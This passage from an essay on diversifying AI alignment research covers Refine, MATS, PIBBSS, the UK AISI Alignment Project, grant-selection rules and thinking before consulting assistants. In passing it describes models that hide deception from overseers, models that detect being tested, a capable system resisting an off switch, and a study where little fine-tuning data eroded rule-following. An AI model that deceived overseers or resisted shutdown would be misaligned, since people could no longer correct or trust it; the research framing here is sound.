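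That last remedy is in tension with the theory behind Refine. Someone who knows the state of the art can avoid repeating it, and Shimi expected a shared understanding of the problem to save mentors the effort of translating newcomers' ideas into relevant ones. But learning about existing work also teaches people to see the problem as existing researchers see it. A programme needs to teach enough of this work to make participants' ideas relevant without making them think like everyone else, and five participants were too few to show how much that is.

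By November 2022 Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of producing new researchers, which he argued leaves the hard question of how to solve alignment to the next generation. That could make sense if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own, but he thought time was short and wanted to work on the question himself. SERI MATS was also expanding and seemed open to using some of his ideas. Conjecture planned no second cohort.

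### What a cohort of five can show

Zero successes out of five is compatible with a useful programme. If each participant independently had a one in ten chance of starting a radically different agenda, a cohort of five would produce none 59% of the time. At one in five, it would produce none 33% of the time. The result is good evidence only against success rates above about 45%, which nobody should have expected. In a field with a handful of approaches, one new and worthwhile agenda for every ten people trained would be excellent.

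The verdict also came early. By the end of 2023, one participant, Tamsin Leake, had founded Orthogonal, a small organisation with its own agenda in the mathematical theory of agents, and another, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had co-founded Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. Whether either agenda counts as radically different is a matter of judgement, and both participants might have done the same without Refine. Shimi had no comparison group of similar applicants he had rejected, so neither the 0 out of 5 nor the later successes can be confidently attributed to the programme.

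Refine's result is evidence against the idea that twelve weeks with a sympathetic generalist would reliably turn unusual people into founders of new agendas, but it provides almost no evidence about whether incubators can diversify a field at all.

### Apprentices and outsiders

SERI MATS, now called MATS, took the opposite approach and apprenticed participants to established researchers. It has grown much larger since then, and its summer 2026 programme had about 2,200 applicants for some 120 places, with about 100 mentors. A commenter who took part in the 2021–22 pilot remembered it as more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than later programmes.

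MATS's current selection process for empirical research favours applicants who are already close to the field. Language models grade each application, and research skill makes up half the score. MATS multiplies that half by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects they chose, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant. If each component is marked out of ten, an applicant from a distant field with perfect marks scores 8, the same as an applicant with directly relevant experience and eights throughout. This is reasonable if mentors need people who can help with their projects straight away, but it would be a poor way to find people from distant fields, such as the linguist whom Refine never reached.

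Apprenticeship has produced new agendas, so people can evidently learn someone else's agenda and then leave it. MATS reports that 10% of the alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active, and that 80% work directly in AI safety or security. The organisations it lists include Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. Simplex works on computational mechanics, a theory from physics that its researchers use to study how models represent information. Several alumni told MATS that they had started organisations to pursue a specific agenda.

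These figures come from MATS and count careers and companies, so they cannot show how many framings the alumni hold. Timaeus and Simplex use different mathematics, but both try to make AI safer by understanding what happens inside a model. Survey results probably also overstate the programme's success, because alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes answered its survey, and that 78% of those were working on alignment.

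PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, seeks variety by recruiting researchers from sciences that study complex systems, such as biology and physics. Its fellowship pairs them with AI safety mentors for three months. They already have their own concepts and standards from years of training in another discipline. Shimi thought PIBBSS had assembled a more diverse group than Refine, although it too had trouble attracting people from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

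The mentor still matters in this design, because a biologist who spends three months with an interpretability researcher may develop a biologist's view of alignment or may adopt the mentor's. No study appears to have compared what MATS and PIBBSS alumni think the alignment problem is several years later. Such a comparison would be far more useful here than another count of how many still work in the field.

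### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tried to recruit from other disciplines on a much larger scale. Its Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, pays established academics to apply their own tools to alignment. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving supports this approach by pointing to theoretical computer science, where one idea has sometimes made an apparently impossible problem manageable. Public-key cryptography, for example, grew out of the observation that some mathematical operations are easy to carry out and hard to reverse. Because people have approached alignment from so few angles, Irving thinks a new one is more likely to transform it than it would be in a mature field.

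The examples are real, but in all of them someone found the idea. A fair estimate would also include the problems that outsiders worked on for decades without success. Irving concedes that every project may fail, but argues that failure could still be worth the money. If alignment turns out to be fundamentally hard, evidence of that would help governments and companies decide how much time they need and what to deploy.

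UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The successful projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). They share £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

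Three of the projects give an idea of the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive anyone.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what happens when designers choose what a system remembers and forgets.
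- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

These projects seem to pose the problem differently. LawZero wants to avoid building an agent that needs restraining, the economists treat the surrounding institutions as part of what has to be designed, and the Stanford project fits naturally into Basinland. Other grants stay closer to existing work. For example, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) describes a project on models that can tell when someone is testing them, which falls under several research areas the Alignment Project had already listed as priorities. Sixty grants in many disciplines could therefore contain only a few framings or as many as sixty, depending on how much of the funder's description of the problem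 each team kept.

Funders cannot easily avoid describing the problem. Irving and Lau want the field to write precise problem statements in the language of each discipline, but these statements also carry a framing, much as a mentor does. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* somewhat reduces the risk of favoring a single framing by including both the question of how to stop AI systems that attempt dangerous actions and the question of how to design systems that never attempt them. An economist who thinks neither question is the right one would find it harder to show that a proposal was relevant.

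Some of the money comes from companies whose own approach the research might show to be inadequate. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) explains that the company contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total, because today's dominant methods may not scale as it expects. The field would then need foundational work done elsewhere, and OpenAI wants some of it to be "uncorrelated" with its own. The company says it had no influence on the selection and that its grant only allowed the programme to fund more proposals that reviewers had already approved. That protects the first round, but organisations hoping for later funding may still prefer not to annoy a large donor. There is no evidence that this has happened.

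In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer, but the Alignment Project now says on its website that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The website gives no reason for the change, but says UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### Work by established alignment researchers

Most of the sixty projects have had too little time to produce much. Meanwhile, researchers already working on AI safety have tested one of the field's prominent methods in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). In this method, developers train a model on documents about how it ought to behave before they turn it into an assistant. They hope the model will absorb the underlying values and apply them in situations that later training never covered.

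Baines and colleagues invented a world of trading ships and trained a model on documents in which dispatchers follow a charter of rules, even when it costs them money. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced only 164 of those decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. The two models were hard to tell apart in conversation and endorsed the charter about equally.

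Models also poorly followed rules that they had read about but never practised. The charter had seven clauses, and Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of only five. In the largest model, the documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53%. Baines and colleagues tested public versions of the technique, and they caution that AI companies may use better ones.

This is useful evidence for the dispute between Adversaria and Basinland. Someone who believes in Basinland might see such documents as a way to start training near a good basin, and needs to know how easily a small later error pushes the model out of it. The evidence doesn't show whether paying outsiders produces new framings, because the people who wrote the paper work at Arcadia Impact and Resolution, which are both already devoted to AI safety.

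Resolution, which Irving co-founded with colleagues from UK AISI and researchers from Timaeus, aims for variety in a different way. In its launch announcement, it argues that safety research at the AI companies has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. It plans to put several theoretical approaches in one organisation, under research directors who each control their own hiring and direction. People who share a building can combine ideas every week, while separate groups might do so every six months.

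Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in firm funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. The full amount is large for the field. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, it is more than four times what the Alignment Project divided among sixty teams. A single funder is giving it to one organisation, whose directors all report to Irving. The directors may well disagree about methods, but Resolution hires people who accept its view that alignment needs principled reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. A funder that wanted to keep other framings alive would have to look elsewhere, though Resolution plans to pass on a small part of the grant to outside researchers.

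### Choosing grants that reviewers disagree about

A funder can invite unusual proposals and then reject them all at review. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how reviewers scored novel proposals in a medical research competition. They randomly assigned 150 short, anonymized proposals among 142 researchers, who gave 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in earlier research. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

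Lower scores for novel work may not be a mistake, since many novel ideas are bad and the experiment did not test which proposals would have succeeded. Medicine also has much firmer standards than alignment. Alignment reviewers have less basis for judging an unfamiliar proposal, so they could be more suspicious of it or, having seen so few approaches succeed, more forgiving. The finding is a good reason for alignment funders to check their own scores for the same pattern.

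Funders can protect minority views by not averaging reviewers' opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a system called the S-process, in which several recommenders each specify how valuable an extra dollar would be to each applicant, given how much that applicant has already received. The funders decide how much weight each recommender gets. Software then directs each recommender's share of the money to where that recommender values it most, so one recommender's enthusiasm can be enough to secure a grant. The fund designed the system to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable.

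In a hypothetical example, three reviewers judge proposals independently. Each has a 30% chance of supporting a good but unfamiliar proposal and a 10% chance of supporting a bad one, and there are nine bad proposals for every good one.

| Rule for funding | Good proposals funded | Bad proposals funded | Share of grants that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three support it | 22% | 3% | 46% |
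| At least one supports it | 66% | 27% | 21% |

Funding any proposal that has one supporter funds three times as many of the good proposals, but most of the grants then go to bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the value of a good project compares with the cost of a bad one. If one new framing could change the whole field, a funder should accept many failures to get it. The S-process also limits how much of the money a recommender with poor judgement can misdirect. It does not help a framing that no recommender finds exciting, so the choice of recommenders matters as much as the funding rule.

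Another way is a partial lottery, which O'Connor and Wu suggested for cases where experts cannot agree. Reviewers remove the proposals that fall below a minimum standard, then draw the winners at random from the rest. If the Alignment Project had drawn its 60 grants from the 101 shortlisted proposals, each would have had a 59% chance. Ten proposals that shared an unpopular framing would have won about six grants on average, even if the final reviewers disliked it. But the institute had already rejected about seven in eight applicants before the shortlist, partly for relevance and feasibility. A lottery protects only the proposals that reach the draw, and those with an unfamiliar framing are more likely to be rejected at the earlier stage.

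The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which fund unconventional medical research. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed the applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Of those who replied, 63% thought the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. Only 40% supported it for other kinds of grant, and most said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small grants in 2022 and has since reported a more diverse group of applicants and award-holders. Evidence that lotteries lead to more original discoveries is much harder to find than evidence about who gets the money and how applicants feel about the method.

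### What the variety costs

People working on new agendas get weaker mentoring. A MATS fellow can ask a mentor who has spent years on the same questions, but the founder of a new agenda has no such mentor. A generalist can criticise the founder's reasoning but doesn't know which experiments usually fail. The Alignment Project tries to help by letting its academics discuss their work with an alignment researcher at UK AISI, but this takes up the time of the scarcest people in the field. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers is already holding back new organisations, and that its own hiring may make this worse. It does not currently plan to take on people who still need substantial mentoring, so other organisations will have to train them.

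Evaluation also takes more effort, because reviewers have to assess an unfamiliar framing as well as the research done within it. For Refine, Shimi recruited five established researchers, each with a different agenda, to look at what five participants produced. Funders tend to fall back on what they can count, such as papers or jobs in the field, but a programme can do well on both even if everyone in it works within the same framing.

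Most of the projects will fail, and a funder has to plan for that. If each of sixty projects had an independent 5% chance of opening up an important new line of work, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would succeed, but about 57 would still be expected to fail, at a cost of more than £25 million. If each had only a 1% chance, the programme would more likely than not produce no important new line of work. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A funder could learn something about the odds by running several rounds and following the projects for years, but Refine stopped after one cohort, and the Alignment Project may not run again in its present form.

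## Thinking without an assistant before consulting one

A funder can pay an economist or a biologist to bring new concepts to alignment, but the newcomer may begin by asking an AI assistant what the alignment problem is. If sixty teams do that, they will all start from similar descriptions. One way to avoid this is an unassisted phase, a set period in which researchers form their own view of a problem before they consult an assistant. A single researcher can adopt it without money or permission.

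No alignment organisation appears to have published a standard procedure. A full version might go like this:

1. Pick a problem and a time limit, anything from an afternoon to two weeks.
2. Without an assistant, write down what the difficulty is, what this account takes for granted and what would count as a solution.
3. Sketch at least two approaches, with a result that would show each one is failing.
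4. Save a dated copy and leave it unedited.
5. Consult an assistant, colleagues and the literature, and note every change to the account and the reason for it.

The last two steps matter because people forget what they used to think. Suppose a researcher is studying a training method that removes most of a model's deceptive behaviour. Before consulting an assistant, she writes that the remaining deception may be the kind overseers can't see. The assistant then gives her a competent plan for measuring how often the model deceives people. If her final proposal is about measurement, the dated copy of her notes shows that she dropped her original worry without anyone answering it. She may still prefer the assistant's version, but she now has to give a reason.

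### Why think before reading or asking

This advice predates today's assistants. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, writes in *How I do research* that he starts by staring at a problem alone and ignoring existing work as far as he can. He asks what the problem is, what is confusing about it and what a solution would look like. These questions are close to asking for a framing. He later thought this approach had kept him from anchoring on other people's ideas. He also expected most existing work in such a young field to be confused, so he didn't think he was missing much. Once he has a solution, he tries to break it, works out why it broke and starts again.

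In *Under what circumstances is “don’t look at existing research” good advice?* (2019), Kaj Sotala asks how far this advice generalises. He quotes similar advice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, which warned that people who plan to study first and contribute later end up trying to absorb as much information as possible. But someone who invents their own physics without studying existing physics becomes a crank. Sotala points out that in most fields, amateurs share some intuitive assumption that is wrong for reasons they are unlikely to discover alone.

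Turner limited his advice to young fields and to those that depend on philosophy. Sotala doubted that age was the right test, since philosophy itself is old. A better test may be how many existing results a newcomer could check and rely on. Alignment has more of these than it did in 2019, when Turner wrote, so a newcomer who ignores all existing work now misses more.

Some people compromise by thinking first and reading afterwards. A contributor to *how do you balance reading and thinking*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, sometimes sketches a quick model of a topic before starting on the literature, and finds that this helps them ask the right questions early. *Paper reading as a Cargo Cult* recommends reading heavily once a researcher has a direction and knows what is missing, as Einstein did when he realised he needed differential geometry and learned it.

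Another argument for delaying the assistant applies even to someone who has done the reading. Wang (2026), in *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing*, describes an author who has written that a mechanism explains a recurring result, although her evidence shows only that the result recurs. While trying to fix the sentence, she returns to notes she had filed under "persistence through change" and begins to wonder what persists and through what kind of change. Then an assistant offers a correct, more cautious sentence. She understands it, accepts it and moves on without ever working out how her notes fit together.

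Checking the assistant's answer more carefully would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with it. Wang thinks a useful paper is less likely to have this effect, because its author was answering a different question and the reader still has to work out how it applies to her own. Wang is a philosopher arguing from an invented case, without data, but identifies a loss that ordinary advice about verifying AI output doesn't cover.

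### Alone first, then together

Psychologists had been comparing solitary work with group work for decades before AI assistants were available. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, reviewed 22 experiments that compared brainstorming groups with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments, and there was no difference in the other four, all of which used groups of two.

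Diehl and Stroebe then ran their own experiments to find out why. The main cause was that only one person in a group can speak at a time. When they made people in separate rooms wait for a light before speaking, output fell by roughly half, even if those people couldn't hear one another. This makes the result a poor guide to AI assistants, which don't make anyone wait for a turn. It shows that groups waste time, but is much weaker evidence about whether other people's ideas narrow one's own.

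Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, tested working alone before working in a group, the sequence that an unassisted phase borrows. They asked 44 students on a product design course, in groups of four, to invent consumer products. Each group worked together for 30 minutes on one task. On another, its members spent 10 minutes alone and then 20 minutes together. Starting alone produced about 28 ideas per session, compared with 12 for working together throughout, and judges rated the ideas higher on average. It also produced better top ideas, which matter most when a group will pursue only one or two.

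Some of that advantage again comes from four people working in parallel for ten minutes. The rise in quality is harder to explain by parallel work, and gives a better reason to expect a similar benefit when one of the partners is a machine.

Several periods alone may work better than a single one at the start. In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people saw their partners' solutions after every round, some every third round, and some never. Constant contact improved the average solution but made groups less likely to find the best one. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as people who worked alone, and their average solution was about as good as with constant contact. The constant-contact groups had a milder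 form of the problem in Zollman's model, where researchers who see everyone's results abandon good options too soon.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that when participants could save their best solution and reload it later, their average improved but they explored less, much as if they had been watching their partners all the time. Likewise, a researcher who writes down a framing and keeps returning to it could anchor on that framing instead of on the assistant's. This is one reason to ask for at least two approaches in the written record.

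The puzzle had a correct answer that a computer could score, so participants could see at once which route was better and copy it. People comparing two framings of alignment have no such score, so they can't immediately tell which framing is better.

### Whether the work is better

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 participants read a set of documents, some more relevant or trustworthy than others, and write an essay defending a decision about a civic question. They gave them either 10 or 30 minutes. One group could use a language model only in the first third of that time, another only in the last third, another throughout and another never.

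With 30 minutes, people who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than people who had the model from the start. With 10 minutes, those who had the model from the start wrote better essays. Extra time greatly improved the essays of those who began alone but did little for the others, which suggests that people who start with an assistant don't use the extra time to think. People given the model early had it for as long as people given it late, so comparing them can separate the effect of order from that of the amount of help.

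Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups. Someone who starts with an assistant and does worse because of it is therefore unlikely to notice.

The results favour the assistant more on short creative tasks. Wong and Qiu (2026), in *Think first, ChatGPT later*, asked 196 university students to improve a product without AI, with free use of ChatGPT, or by generating their own ideas and then developing them with ChatGPT. Students who used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative solutions, while those who thought first did no better than those who worked without AI.

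The difference may come from what the tasks demand. A person can hand in a good product idea taken from a model, but to defend a decision against conflicting documents, they need to have read the documents and formed a view. Working out what makes alignment difficult is more like the second task, at least for researchers who will have to defend their view for years. The case for thinking first is therefore probably stronger there than in product design.

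### Whether people's ideas stay different

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, had 60 people think of arguments for a claim about health, for example that being sleepy all day raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 immediately, while the rest had to write three ideas of their own first. The first group's ideas overlapped more with the model's suggestions, with an average score of 0.899 against 0.648 for the second group.

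Part of this is almost inevitable, because someone who has already written three ideas has less room for the model's. People who thought first also produced more ideas (5.6 against 3.9), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Each person's own ideas were about equally varied in both groups. Qin and colleagues did not measure how alike different people's ideas were, which is what would matter to a research field.

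Dong and Yakura (2026) did measure it, in an experiment with 644 writers reported in the preprint *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. Each writer produced metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked alone, a second saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, and a third wrote their own metaphors before the model suggested ways to explain them. The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the others on the same topic, so lower numbers mean more variety.

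| Writers | Alone | Saw AI metaphors first | Own metaphor, AI explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura found that seeing the model's metaphors made writers' own metaphors more alike. When writers came up with the metaphor themselves, the variety was statistically indistinguishable from that of people who had no AI. But when the comparison also included the explanations, the writing in both AI groups was more alike than in the unaided group. If researchers in a field came up with their own ideas before consulting an assistant, those ideas could stay varied while their papers still read the same.

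This supports leaving the idea to the human, but the experiment didn't quite test an unassisted phase. The model never proposed a rival metaphor to anyone in the third group. A researcher who follows the full procedure will later ask an assistant for criticism and alternatives, and may then drop the original idea. The experiment can't show how often that would happen.

Variety was highest among non-native speakers who worked with the model in their own language and translated at the end. Dong and Yakura call this evidence directional because they planned the comparison only as exploratory. Still, alignment researchers could easily write their first account of a problem in whichever language they think in.

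Other work also suggests that the stage at which people contribute matters. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares ways of generating product ideas. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas, followed by an arrangement in which a person identified the problem and the AI solved it. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment that split story writing into planning, drafting, reviewing and revising, with a human doing one of these jobs and AI systems doing the rest. Changing which job the human did changed the balance between the stories' creativity and their variety.

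This variety is useful only if some of the extra ideas are good. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) examines human ideas in regions that AI systems rarely cover and concludes that some of them are good. The gaps persisted across 66 models and when people worked with an AI. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, unaided non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than those of native speakers, and raters judged them to be about as good.

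### Whether people think better afterwards

In a second task, Wong and Qiu's students invented a product without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT freely fell back to the level of students who had never had it, while those who had thought first and then used ChatGPT now did best. This suggests that thinking first is a form of practice that helps with later tasks. Zhi and colleagues cite a similar result from mathematics teaching, where a model's explanations helped students most on a later test if they had attempted the problems first.

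*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments on after-effects, though neither had a group that worked alone before getting help. In the first, 460 people listed unusual uses for everyday objects. Some saw a list of uses from GPT-4o, some saw a list of strategies for finding uses, and some saw nothing. After a minute of playing the game Snake, everyone tried a new object unaided. People who had seen strategies were less original than people who had seen nothing, and each person's ideas were more alike. People who had seen a list of uses showed no significant loss of originality or variety.

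In the second experiment, 640 people had to find one word that linked three others ("book" for shelf, log and worm). Those who had received guidance from the model were later 10.6 percentage points less accurate than those who had received no help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Those who had received only answers were not significantly less accurate.

Coaching did more harm than answers did. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have overloaded or tired people, in which case the effect would be short-lived. If the effect does last, it is especially worrying for framings, because a framing is more like a strategy than an answer. It directs how a person looks for solutions to many problems. An assistant that declines to solve a problem but offers a way of thinking about it might then influence a researcher more than one that proposes an experiment.

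In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the best-known study of after-effects and one of the smallest, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. In a fourth session, people who switched from writing unaided to using ChatGPT remembered more and showed more widespread brain connectivity than those who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided.

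Only 18 people came back for that session, nine for each order, so one or two unusual participants can change the result. Brain connectivity also doesn't measure how well people think. The preprint is consistent with Wong and Qiu's result but adds little evidence for it.

### From short tasks to alignment

Nearly all these participants were students or paid online volunteers who spent less than an hour on the task, so the caution about Doshi and Hauser's story writers applies here too. Experienced people may gain less from starting with an assistant. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, as in Doshi and Hauser's, the model's suggestions mostly improved weaker work and did little for the best.

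The experimenters also chose the problem in almost every case. The few studies that had participants formulate a problem give mixed results. Lin (2026), in *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*, had 32 design students work on the same brief with and without AI. Expert raters scored the AI-assisted work higher on problem framing but lower on innovation. Wang reports that in Wu, Kim and Lin (2026), people who had AI help formulating a strategic problem came up with more alternatives but were less focused.

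An assistant may well help an individual pose a problem better. But Lin's raters scored each student's work separately, so 32 problem statements could all have scored well even if they were identical. An alignment researcher might reasonably risk framing a problem the same way as others to get a clearer question, but a funder who had paid for a variety of framings would be disappointed.

The bigger limitation is that a researcher thinking alone still relies on her mentor's assumptions and everything she has read, which by now probably includes a good deal of text written with AI. As an invented example, suppose ten researchers would each have a 20% chance of reaching a neglected framing if they thought alone, and a 5% chance if they asked an assistant first. If their chances are independent, at least one of the ten reaches it 89% of the time after thinking alone, against 40% after asking.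 Now suppose there is an even chance that their shared training prevents all of them from reaching that framing, however long they think alone. The 89% then falls to 45%.

Thinking without an assistant first can therefore protect differences that people already have, but it is much less likely to create new ones. It should be most useful for people like the Alignment Project's economists and physicists, who bring their own concepts, and least useful for apprentices who have all spent a year with the same mentor.

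### What it costs and who would comply

Qin and colleagues' participants took 24% longer when they had to think first (711 seconds against 575), although they also tended to produce more. A week of solitary work would take up about 8% of a twelve-week programme like Refine. Zhi and colleagues' results suggest that insisting on the rule is a mistake when a deadline is close, because people who were short of time did better when they used the model from the start.

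Researchers will also repeat known mistakes. A newcomer might spend the week designing an off switch for a dangerous system, then learn that a capable system could have reasons to stop anyone from using it. If the first consultation exposes the mistake, the newcomer loses a few days and may learn more from working through it than from reading about it. But the newcomer may become attached to the design and defend it, which is why Turner warns against falling in love with one's own solution. A short first phase limits the damage, as does beginning the consultation by asking an assistant or a colleague to look for known objections.

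Enforcement is the weakest part of the practice. Dong and Yakura had to build software into their survey to detect when a writer switched to another window. It gave a warning the first time and ended the session the second time. The task typically took only 20 minutes, yet 65 sessions were ended this way, though some of those writers may only have been checking their email. No research programme could monitor its members like that for a week, and few good researchers would agree to it.

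Many people start with their own thinking without being told to. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which tracked people's problem-solving habits over three surveys, reports that only a minority consulted ChatGPT before thinking for themselves, though that share grew somewhat. But having an assistant available can shorten this first stage. According to *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers generated ideas less often and for less time when they had a language model, and two of the 20 skipped idea generation altogether. One participant explained that they "can't be creative when the AI is good enough".

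The incentives push the same way. In Wong and Qiu's study, participants who used ChatGPT freely did best on the immediate task, and Dong and Yakura's raters preferred metaphors from writers who had seen the model's suggestions. Doshi and Hauser described this social dilemma. Dong and Yakura also cite modelling work in which this kind of AI use spreads because it benefits individuals, even as it reduces the variety the group needs.

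A programme can require a document more easily than it can police behaviour. It could ask each participant for a dated page before the first meeting with a mentor, or set aside an afternoon for writing by hand. Adhikari proposes similar safeguards for AI-assisted research in general, such as time limits, explaining ideas in one's own words and a required piece of writing, but nobody has tested them. Some participants would cheat, but the programme could still compare the pages with what the same people believed six months later.

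A training programme could also run the missing experiment by randomly assigning people to write their account of the alignment problem either before or after consulting an assistant. Readers who didn't know the group assignments could then sort the accounts by framing. If the effect were as large as the average in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis (d = 0.334), the study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than two full cohorts of MATS, and the effect of order alone could easily be smaller.

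## Asking AI assistants for alternative framings

After working out her own view of a problem, a researcher will usually take it to an AI assistant. She can ask for more ideas within her framing, objections to it, or a different statement of the problem. These requests sound alike but lead to very different help.

Take the training method that removes most of a model's deceptive behaviour. The researcher wants to know how to remove the rest.

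If a researcher asks an AI assistant for more ideas for dealing with a model's remaining deception, the assistant might suggest training on harder cases, questioning the model in several languages, or adding a detector that reads the model's internal activity. All of these treat the deception as a quantity to reduce and count a lower score as success.

If a researcher asks for objections, the assistant might object, as a believer in Adversaria would, that the method may have removed only the deception overseers could see. This gives her a reason to doubt her framing but doesn't offer an alternative.

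If a researcher asks for a different statement of the problem, the assistant might ask what useful work a company can safely get from a model it assumes is deceptive. The problem is then to limit what deception can achieve, and a solution is a way of deploying the model that stays safe even when the model lies. The assistant might also ask why deception benefits the model, in which case a solution would change whatever in training rewards deception.

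To check whether a restatement is new, a researcher can ask whether someone could completely solve the original problem without making progress on the new one. A company could remove every measured trace of deception and still have no plan for a model that hides its deception well. It could also restrict what a deceptive model can do without making the model more honest. Suggestions to add harder training cases or an internal detector fail this check because the same score would measure whether either had worked.

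Nearly all the experiments on getting varied answers from AI assistants involve requests for more ideas, usually for products, stories or research proposals, so they give only indirect evidence about getting varied problem statements.

### Why asking again gives similar answers

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text by many people. In post-training, developers then train it to follow instructions and to give answers that human or AI raters prefer. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied how post-training affects the variety of a model's concepts. They treated repeated runs of a model as a population of simulated people, and compared the variation within each "person" with the variation across the population. No model matched the diversity of real people, and models trained on preferences were generally less diverse than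 models trained only to follow instructions.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) offer an explanation in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. A birdwatcher and a software engineer know different things, so they start from different places when asked for an idea. A model merges what millions of people wrote into one distribution, and post-training pushes it towards the answers that raters like on average, so every new session starts from the same place.

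Post-training can make a group of researchers much less likely to encounter a rare framing, even if no single user would notice the change. Suppose a model offers a neglected framing in 1% of sessions. If sixty researchers each ask once, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them sees it. If post-training cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to 6%, though 99 in 100 users would have got the same answer either way.

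Newer models do not clearly fix this. Deng and colleagues took the first product idea from each of ten separate sessions and counted how many categories those ideas covered. Ten people covered 14.3 on average, GPT-4o covered 8.7, and the much more recent GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports that later models mostly gave more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but those models wrote long lists in which they could see and avoid their earlier answers. A research community is more like the separate sessions, because each person opens a new chat.

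Asking a different company's model helps less than one might hope. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for 50 metaphors about time each, and most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver." Combining models works somewhat better for product ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* measures variety as the average distance between ideas, where 0 means identical. A pool drawn equally from four companies' models scored 0.763, close to the 0.773 for students' ideas. The most varied of the four models scored 0.756 alone, and the four averaged 0.736. Pooling therefore adds little over using the most varied model, but it is a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't know which model that is.

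### Different starting points

If every session starts from the same place, the obvious remedy is to vary the starting point, which Deng and colleagues did with personas. They asked 99 people and 99 sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness products each, then sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form the product took. Of the 810 possible combinations, people covered 208 and plain GPT-4o covered 89.

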